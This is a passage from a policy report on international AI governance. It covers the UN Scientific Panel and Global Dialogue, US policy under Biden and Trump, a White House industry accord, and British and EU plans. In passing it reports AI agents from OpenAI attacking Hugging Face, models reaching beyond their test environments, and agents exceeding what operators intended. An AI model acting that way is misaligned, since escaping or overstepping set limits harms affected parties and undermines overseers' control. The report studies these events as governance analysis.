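
The last major change was to what the Dialogue could produce. The UN's 17 July draft called for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's ambassador, and her Spanish counterpart gave governments until the next day to object; if none did, the text would count as agreed. But the resolution adopted in August replaced the negotiations with consultations and the declaration with "common understandings". Presumably at least one government objected, but the drafts do not show which.

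When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 (2025), the developing countries' bloc, said that it had pushed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue", so it was probably not the source of opposition to a negotiated outcome. ICC, a business lobby, and Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, both opposed formal negotiations between governments. ICC had supported non-binding outcomes so that participants could exchange lessons instead of arguing over wording. Global Partners Digital wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by states because these would leave out everyone else.

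Governments weakened several parts of the proposal during negotiations, but even the more ambitious drafts did not include an inspectorate. They proposed only assessments, discussions and declarations.

### How the Scientific Panel works

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call for applications, the Secretary-General recommended a list of members to the Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or affiliation, and none could be UN employees. Members must disclose conflicts of interest.

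The Panel publishes an annual report, which it presents at the Dialogue, and shorter briefs whenever it considers them necessary. Its co-chairs discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. The reports are not binding. They must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a gap in oversight but is not supposed to tell governments to create an agency to fill it.

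Companies do not have to give the Panel access to their models or records. Its members can consult outside experts informally, but otherwise depend on what researchers, governments and developers choose to publish. This is a serious limitation for a body that studies frontier AI, because developers often know about their most capable systems months before anyone else does.

The resolution did not give the Panel its own budget. The UN supports it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* points out that members are unpaid, which could make it harder for experts from poorer countries to take part.

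Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported concerns that donations from technology companies could compromise the Panel's independence. The donors the Panel thanked in its first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy founded by eBay's creator. Industry is connected more directly through the Panel's 40 experts, four of whom work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Their knowledge could be very useful to a panel without access to company systems, but their membership also lets people with a stake in the findings help write them.

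### How the Global Dialogue works

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The first full session was in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a UN technology summit. The next is due in New York in May 2027. Companies, researchers and campaigners can attend along with governments.

The resolution lists seven broad topics, including safe AI systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and help for developing countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main themes and write a summary of each session. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules or require anyone to follow its conclusions.

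The resolution asks the co-chairs of the New York session to hold consultations with governments afterwards on the priorities for international AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly can also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

### The vote on the Panel's members

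On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States had requested the vote, calling the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions.

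The governments that welcomed the Panel wanted different things from it. China wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. The European Union stressed scientific independence, and the United Kingdom asked the experts to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Oweke writes that the 2025 resolution left those rules vague because governments could not agree on them.

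The size of the majority shows that a scientific panel is popular. It is much weaker evidence of support for an agency, which would demand far more of governments.

### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The Panel (2026) found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them, and that risk management was falling behind. It also described large potential benefits in science, health and education.

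Several findings bear directly on international oversight:

- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.
- Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to voluntary codes, but they are fragmented and rarely measure whether they work.
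- The institutions needed for independent assessments of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic".

Neither the report's executive summary nor its plans for future work mentions an agency, though these findings could support one, since a shared inspectorate could examine systems that most governments can't examine themselves. The Panel may not prescribe policy, so the omission doesn't mean it opposes an agency. It considered it critical for developers, governments and scientists to have somewhere to talk, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option".

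In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticised the report for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He worried that governments would repeat this omission in their policies. The objection matters for verification because inspectors need to know which company or state is responsible for a system. However, Salvaggio acknowledges that the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

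The Panel published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September. The brief examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In announcing it, the Panel said that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. Panel member Qinghua Lu cited incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as practices to build on. The announcement came closer to arguing for international verification than the July report had, but it did not propose an institution to carry it out.

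The brief also shows that the Panel can respond quickly. It appeared within weeks of OpenAI's August decision to slow its work, while a full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Governments had removed the words "early warnings" from the Panel's mandate, but it can still warn of risks by publishing briefs. Oweke notes, however, that short briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

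### What happened in Geneva

In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned that the first Dialogue could not be "reduced to two days of scripted national statements". It described the meeting as the start of a longer process that would continue in New York.

The Geneva session's formal outcome is a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, for governments to use in the 2027 consultations. The seven topics in the Dialogue's mandate did not include an agency, although any government could raise the idea. Governments evidently did not start negotiating a risk framework there, since Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions in November.

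The table places both institutions on the five functions.

| Function | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Yes, from existing research | Hears the Panel's annual report |
| Standard-setting | No | Discusses how to make national approaches compatible |
| Incident reporting | Can analyse known incidents, but nobody has to report to it | No |
| Verification | No | No |
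| Enforcement | No | No |

### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of the Panel and the Dialogue see them as institutions that can grow. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes the Dialogue as a "potentially consequential step" for countries that want a say in rules they did not write. Oweke notes that governments could use the Compact's review to let the Dialogue negotiate agreements, or to start work on an international legal instrument for AI.

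Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC published its first assessment. Having a shared account of the science made it harder for governments to dispute that there was a problem. The UN's scientific panel on AI could similarly give them a common basis for capability thresholds.

The climate precedent is less encouraging about speed and strength. The first binding limits on emissions came in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, nine years after the IPCC began work, and covered only developed countries. Sometimes the treaty comes before the scientific panel, as when governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992 but did not set up the equivalent panel until 2012. Scientific advice can make a treaty easier to negotiate if governments want one.

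Sceptics can argue that weak institutions make strong ones less likely. A government facing demands for an agency can reply that the UN already has a panel and a forum, and that everyone should wait for the 2027–28 review. Diplomats have limited time and the UN has little money, so the two new bodies may use up resources that could have gone towards negotiating a stronger one. Chatham House does not make this argument, but it called the new arrangements "mostly powerless" and doubted that they could broker the cooperation needed to prevent a catastrophe. It still preferred imperfect cooperation to none.

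The history of nuclear testing lends some support to both views. In 1955 the General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, partly to deflect a proposal for an immediate end to nuclear explosions. This gave more time to governments that wanted to keep testing, but the committee's reports on radioactive fallout later helped build the case for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

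There is little sign that governments would have been willing to create something stronger without the Panel and the Dialogue, so there is little reason to think the two are a substitute for an agency. The 2025 drafts contained no inspections, and the United States opposed even a panel that can only summarise research. Pressure for stronger measures has also grown since the Panel started work. When the Panel released its July report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026), and his Bridgetown appeal in November went further.

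The case for a first step is plausible but untested. Oweke expects the Compact's review between October 2027 and August 2028, so the review may not end by the deadline Guterres proposed in November 2026. He acknowledges that governments could use the review to close both institutions.

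## The United States from Biden to Trump

Neither President Biden nor President Trump has supported an international agency with the power to inspect AI developers. Biden's officials preferred voluntary commitments and cooperation among allies, though they were willing to work through the UN. Trump's officials reject any global governance of AI. In September 2026 Trump got six companies to agree to outside audits, but the system is voluntary and gives the UN and foreign governments no role.

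### Voluntary commitments under Biden

Biden's policy began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts, and share information about risks. The White House did not create a body to check whether they kept these promises. It announced at the same time that it would work with allies on "a strong international framework" for governing AI.

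In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any existing model had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also directed officials to lead work on an international framework, partly by encouraging other countries to support voluntary commitments like the American ones, an approach that did not require an inspectorate.

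On the day Biden signed the order, the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that follow the code look for risks before and after they release a model, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. Since 2025 they have been able to report their practices to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but no outside party has to verify these reports.

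The Biden administration used the UN mainly to build agreement on principles. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted and more than 120 countries co-sponsored. It encourages governments to promote safe and trustworthy AI and to help developing countries benefit from it. The resolution is not binding and does not cover military uses.

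In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The institutes compared methods for testing models and tried some tests together. An international agency would need these testing skills too. But the American institute could examine a company's unreleased model only if the company agreed.

No senior Biden official is known to have publicly endorsed an IAEA-style agency or rejected one by name. The administration came closest to taking a position when it responded to the Advisory Body's interim report by calling new UN panels and funds "premature". Officials who thought it too early for a scientific panel were unlikely to support UN inspections. But the word suggests that they objected to the timing more than the principle, and in September 2024 the United States accepted the Global Digital Compact,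 which promised a scientific panel.

Even a president who wanted an AI agency would have struggled to bring the United States into one, because joining a treaty of this kind normally requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate approved the IAEA's statute in 1957, but in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear test explosions that President Clinton had signed three years earlier. Voluntary commitments need no votes in Congress, so Biden could arrange them within months and his successor could drop them just as quickly.

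### How Trump's position hardened

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, though Vance said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI instead of strangling it.

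The administration was more suspicious of international bodies in its AI Action Plan, published that July. The plan supported cooperation among like-minded nations but complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). It listed the G7 and the OECD alongside the UN, so the complaint extended to forums that Biden had favoured. It proposed that American diplomats argue for lighter rules inside these bodies.

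In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not explain how the system would work, and it would check on biological weapons rather than on AI. But the proposal shows that his administration does not object to every kind of international verification.

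Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised control of AI at the Security Council the next day. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that he also called "so-called 'existential risks'" one of several ideological fixations that stood in the way of progress. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States believes that the UN is the wrong venue for managing AI and that countries should control their own policies.

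Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that the UN was not trying to take that control away. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports him saying that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN would only provide platforms for cooperation. Gill was right about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, since neither can regulate anyone, but Kratsios may have been more worried about what they could become.

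This worry helps to explain why the United States voted against the Panel's members in February 2026. Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, told the General Assembly that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, the Associated Press reported. She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she complained that the selection of the experts had not been transparent. The complaint about selection concerns the Panel itself. The other two objections apply better to a future agency, because the Panel's 40 scientists summarise research and have no authority over AI.

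The vote was also a change of tactics, since six months earlier the United States had let the General Assembly create the Panel without demanding a vote. In between, Trump had ordered officials to withdraw the country from dozens of international organisations, so its opposition to the Panel was probably part of a wider retreat from the UN.

Kratsios repeated the message at the Delhi summit eight days after the vote, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He accused the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", although it had not yet held its first full session. He also announced help for countries that wanted to buy American AI, including finance for developing countries and a Peace Corps branch to send technical volunteers.

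By June 2026 the State Department was considering narrower forms of cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, described the administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov/FCW quotes him as saying that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. Such cooperation could include incident reporting, but Helberg did not suggest inspections of American companies.

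Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. He said he wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while watching it closely. The following day, Kratsios argued in the Security Council against new global governance structures. According to the Russian state outlet RT, he said that AI's rapid development was not a reason to put it under international control. Supporters of an agency usually cite that speed as their main reason for urgency.

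### The administration's case against an agency

The administration's first argument is about sovereignty. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that AI governance had to be local because it should serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people". Countries value jobs, privacy and free speech differently, and voters can remove a national government whose AI rules they dislike, but not an international agency. In his view, international efforts are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

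This objection is serious against a global body that writes rules for everyone, but weaker against one that only checks commitments governments have already made. States join the IAEA and sign its inspection agreements by choice, and the NPT lets them leave with three months' notice. The United States let Soviet inspectors visit its missile bases under the 1987 INF Treaty because it wanted to inspect Soviet ones. Relying only on national rules can also undermine other countries' sovereignty. If an American company's AI agents attacked a hospital abroad, the patients would have had no say in the rules that company followed.

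Competition with China is the second argument. "We're leading now over China by a lot," Trump said at the UN, and he promised to keep it that way, ABC News reported. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the 2025 speech, says Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would lead the world in AI permanently. An agency that could slow frontier development would hurt the leading country the most. Its inspectors might also pass American secrets to China, which could sign up and then cheat.

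The risk of cheating is a reason to demand good verification, or to refuse an agreement that can't provide it. The fear of spying is easier to deal with, because an AI agency could let the United States turn away inspectors who are Chinese nationals, just as states can refuse individual IAEA inspectors. Leaks would still be possible, and they could do more damage than in the nuclear case because a stolen AI model is easy to copy. But inspections would also let American officials see inside Chinese laboratories, which would be more useful to the United States if its lead shrank.

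The administration also distrusts the organisations that would run an agency. It worries that China would use them to spread its own surveillance standards, and Kratsios has warned that centralised control over AI could become a tool of tyranny. These fears are reasonable, because every member state can take part in UN debates and authoritarian governments have often tried to shape the UN's rules on technology. But boycotting the UN gives China more influence there. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke immediately after Kratsios in 2025 and supported a central role for the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

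Finally, officials fear that rules would delay AI's benefits. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI, which he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Kratsios said the world must not treat AI as it had treated nuclear power, a source of abundance that was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. In his view, a focus on speculative risks also protects established companies from competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

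The delay could do harm. If AI speeds up the search for new medicines, for example, some people will die waiting for treatments that the delay has held back. But nuclear power is a poor example of harm from international inspections. High construction costs, accidents and national regulation held it back far more, and one of the IAEA's jobs is to promote it. The agency's inspections arguably helped the nuclear trade, because they reassured countries selling reactors that buyers would not use them to make weapons. The United States now wants to sell AI systems and chips around the world and might find a similar assurance useful.

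Rejecting an agency also carries risks. Axios (2025) pointed out that if AI caused a disaster, the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to respond. American companies build many of the most capable systems, so an agreement without them would not address much of the danger.

### Self-policing at home

The administration's domestic policy has become stricter than its UN speeches suggest. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their models for government review of cybersecurity and national security risks before public release.

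On 29 September, a week after his UN speech, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord followed a run of AI safety failures that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming yet. By then, Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that its models had reached beyond their test environments.

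An executive order helps explain the accord's title. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed it the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order applies the new term to AI in general, not only to the future systems that OpenAI's founders had in mind.

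Companies that signed the accord agreed to four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They did not set any dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
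| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent party assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the system and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies agreed on these dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Kratsios also attended the meeting. The companies will keep meeting to develop safety standards.

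The accord's audits are a form of verification, because someone outside the company will examine its controls. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's directors, whereas an IAEA inspector does not work for the state under inspection. The published commitments do not let the government block a model after a bad audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

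A voluntary system has some advantages. The administration set it up in weeks, and companies can change their controls as the technology changes. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the signing to explain why the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

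The accord does not change the American position on an international agency. It gives foreign governments no right to see the audits, and no official has suggested using it as the basis for a treaty. If anything, it gives the administration a new reason to say that global oversight is unnecessary. However, the accord provides for outside auditors to look for dangerous capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's claim in 2025 that existential risk was an ideological fixation.

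A milder agency that audited national regulators, as ICAO does, would also have little to audit in the United States. No American regulator is responsible for frontier models, which are covered only by promises and private contracts.

### Dissent in Congress

Many members of Congress in both parties want stricter rules for AI than Trump does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. That September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers submit advanced models to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy.

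By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison by the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

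The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three had become law by early December.

The main provisions of these bills are domestic. None of the bills is known to commit the United States to an international agency or to let foreign inspectors examine American companies. Sponsoring one therefore does not imply support for an IAEA for AI, since a senator can want federal evaluators inside OpenAI and still object to evaluators from the UN.

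The bills could still make an international agency more practical. A Commerce Department regulator would give it an official counterpart with trained evaluators and a legal way to act on a warning. The SAFE AI Act might also create demand for verification abroad. If the government limited how fast American companies could improve their models, those companies would want proof that Chinese developers were following similar limits.

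### What changed and what stayed the same

The two administrations differ most clearly in their attitude to the UN. The Stimson Center noted that the American statement to the Security Council in 2025 differed in tone from earlier ones. Biden's diplomats asked the General Assembly to agree on principles for AI, while Trump's opposed the appointment of scientists to study it. The table compares what each administration has supported internationally.

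| Function | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Shared testing research among allies; initially cool towards a UN panel, then accepted it | Opposed the UN panel's members |
| Standard-setting | A voluntary G7 code and a non-binding UN resolution | Rejects global standards and promotes American ones |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary sharing under the G7 code | A narrow arrangement with China; undecided on wider cooperation |
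| Verification | No international inspections of AI developers | No international inspections of AI developers |
| Enforcement | No international penalties | No international penalties |

Export policy has also changed. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. The rule resembled a nonproliferation regime, but the United States would have run it alone. Trump's officials repealed it, and Kratsios reminded his hosts in Delhi that it had put India in a "supposed second tier". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the new aim as worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models.

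Much of the approach has survived the change of president. Both administrations relied on voluntary promises from companies and preferred to work with governments they trusted. Trump's officials renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it still tests models. The 2026 accord resembles the commitments that Biden obtained from companies in 2023. It adds board oversight and deadlines, but Biden also had an executive order that legally required companies to report their most powerful models.

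A future president with Biden's views would probably support the Scientific Panel again and expand joint testing with allies. This would restore American support for scientific assessment and some standard-setting, but it would not create an inspectorate. Supporters of an IAEA-style agency would still have to persuade the White House to accept international verification, which neither Biden nor Trump accepted, and then win 67 Senate votes for a treaty.

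## The United Kingdom and the European Union

In 2023 the British government reportedly wanted London to host an IAEA-style agency for AI. It settled for an expert report and a national institute that tests models, and it now hopes to agree on common standards through the G20. The European Union passed a law that lets its own officials examine the most capable models. Neither the British government nor the EU's institutions are known to have asked for a UN inspectorate, though some EU governments backed a September 2026 call for global rules.

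### From a London watchdog to the Bletchley summit

British newspapers reported in early June 2023 that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted a global AI authority like the IAEA, based in London, and planned to raise the idea with President Biden. On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference that he wanted the UK to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He did not publish a plan for an agency or say what powers it would have. Before the speech, he had announced an international summit for that autumn.

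The UK chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI that July but did not propose an agency. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly said he wanted to build on the work of existing bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and UNESCO.

In a speech that October, Sunak asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, but he also argued that AI companies should not be left to evaluate their own models. He therefore proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the IPCC, and a British institute to test new models.

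At the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not create an institution. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release.

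The expert panel became the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers to the report but do not approve its wording, whereas they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This makes the AI report quicker to write and harder for governments to weaken, but easier for them to ignore.

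The AI Safety Institute tests frontier models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It has no legal right to examine a model, so it depends on companies to give it access. Together, the report and the institute provide scientific assessment and some voluntary verification.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the UK and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries and the EU supported. Keir Starmer's Labour government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security. Downing Street said it was not aware of the American reasons for refusing.

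The declaration contained no verification measures, so a supporter of stronger global governance could have made the same complaint. But the British government did not follow up with a stronger proposal. Three days later it renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute, which would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The change brought the UK closer to the Trump administration's priorities, though British officials had been deferring to Washington before Trump returned. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* (December 2024), Kariuki, the UK's deputy ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its international leadership in AI governance. The new focus did not rule out an agency. Weapons and cyberattacks are among the dangers that inspectors would most want to check for, but governments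 prefer to discuss them with close allies.

British warnings soon became more urgent. In September 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Lammy told the Security Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). In July 2026 Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper called for global rules and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" (Stan, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*, 2026). The comparison fits the history of the IAEA, which governments founded twelve years after the bombing, but Cooper is not known to have asked for an equivalent for AI.

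### Burnham's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that Britain would act as an "honest broker". He wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The standards would give governments enough transparency and access to prepare for the risks.

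The next day Foreign Secretary Miliband told the Security Council that governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and prepare better for accidents. Xinhua reported that he thought countries would get AI's full benefits only if it was regulated. Transparency could include reporting incidents, but Miliband is not known to have proposed inspections or an international body to carry them out.

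Burnham was more specific on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails that he wants countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
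- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

At the committee, Burnham called the third guardrail "independent verification" and said the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). This resembles Amodei's offer in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

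Burnham's plan covers four of the five functions, leaving out enforcement. The AI Security Institute will offer its expertise to other countries, which would help them with scientific assessment, and it will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The plan also includes incident reporting and a form of verification. The Compact is not yet a proposal for an IAEA-style agency, because Burnham has not said who would employ the experts, whether companies could refuse them, or whether anyone would check that governments were keeping their side of the agreement.

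The plan may still change. Three days before Burnham's appearance, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the government would share its full G20 priorities only after the Miami summit (Collins and Elmore, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027.

Recent incidents explain much of the urgency. In *Artificial intelligence update*, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that the AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported an AI agent going beyond what its operators intended. The minister also said that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were improving faster still.

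On 29 November the institute's directors warned Burnham in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These weaknesses are a reason to want outside checks, but they also limit what the checks could achieve, because an inspector can confirm that a company is following a safety method without knowing whether the method is good enough.

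### The case for standards among willing states

The British approach is quicker than negotiating a treaty and uses an existing body, the AI Security Institute. The institute has tested frontier models since 2023, so it can propose standards based on experience. Governments can adopt those standards without setting up a new organisation and revise them when the technology changes.

Burnham compares the plan to Britain's role in the financial crisis, when it "brought together the world's leading economies" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). At their London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules. Like the Financial Action Task Force, the board relies on its members to review one another's rules and publishes the results. A similar board for AI could at least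 show which governments had stopped supervising their developers.

The main objection is that the states that matter most may not be willing to take part. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the Compact or weaken it until it required nothing new. Trump rejected any global scheme for controlling AI hours before Burnham's UN speech.

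Burnham replies that Britain is unusually well placed to bring the two together because it is America's closest ally and also works with China, India and Brazil. At the Liaison Committee he deliberately borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Six American companies had already agreed with Trump to hire outside auditors, so a Compact that let each country organise its own checks would require little more of Washington. To win American support, the text would probably have to let companies keep choosing their auditors.

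Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who had helped to write a parliamentary report on AI safety, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have legitimate secrets, and publishing the details of a safety system can help attackers. But if the company decides what to redact, the public cannot tell whether it is hiding a trade secret or a bad result.

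British critics say Burnham should also work with countries that are already willing. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, wanted Britain to join the September call for global rules and then offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it. He suspected the government held back partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Burnham said the G20 plan would bring in such initiatives. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, went much further and called for a new international AI safety agency and a treaty to pause work on superintelligence.

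Jones's explanation is plausible, and the caution would be understandable, because British experts would know much less about the systems they want to regulate if the institute lost its access to American models. But because that access depends on American goodwill, the UK has a reason not to ask for inspections that the US government opposes.

### A European panel and a European regulator

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 to call for a global scientific panel to advise governments on AI's risks and benefits. She quoted a public statement by AI experts that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but her model for the panel was the IPCC, not the IAEA. She also hoped that the EU's AI Act, then a draft, would become a blueprint for the rest of the world.

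At Bletchley two months later, von der Leyen also supported common safety standards, a procedure for reporting every significant incident and an international system of alerts. Her requests cover scientific assessment, standard-setting and incident reporting, and the AI Act would provide the remaining functions in Europe.

The Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

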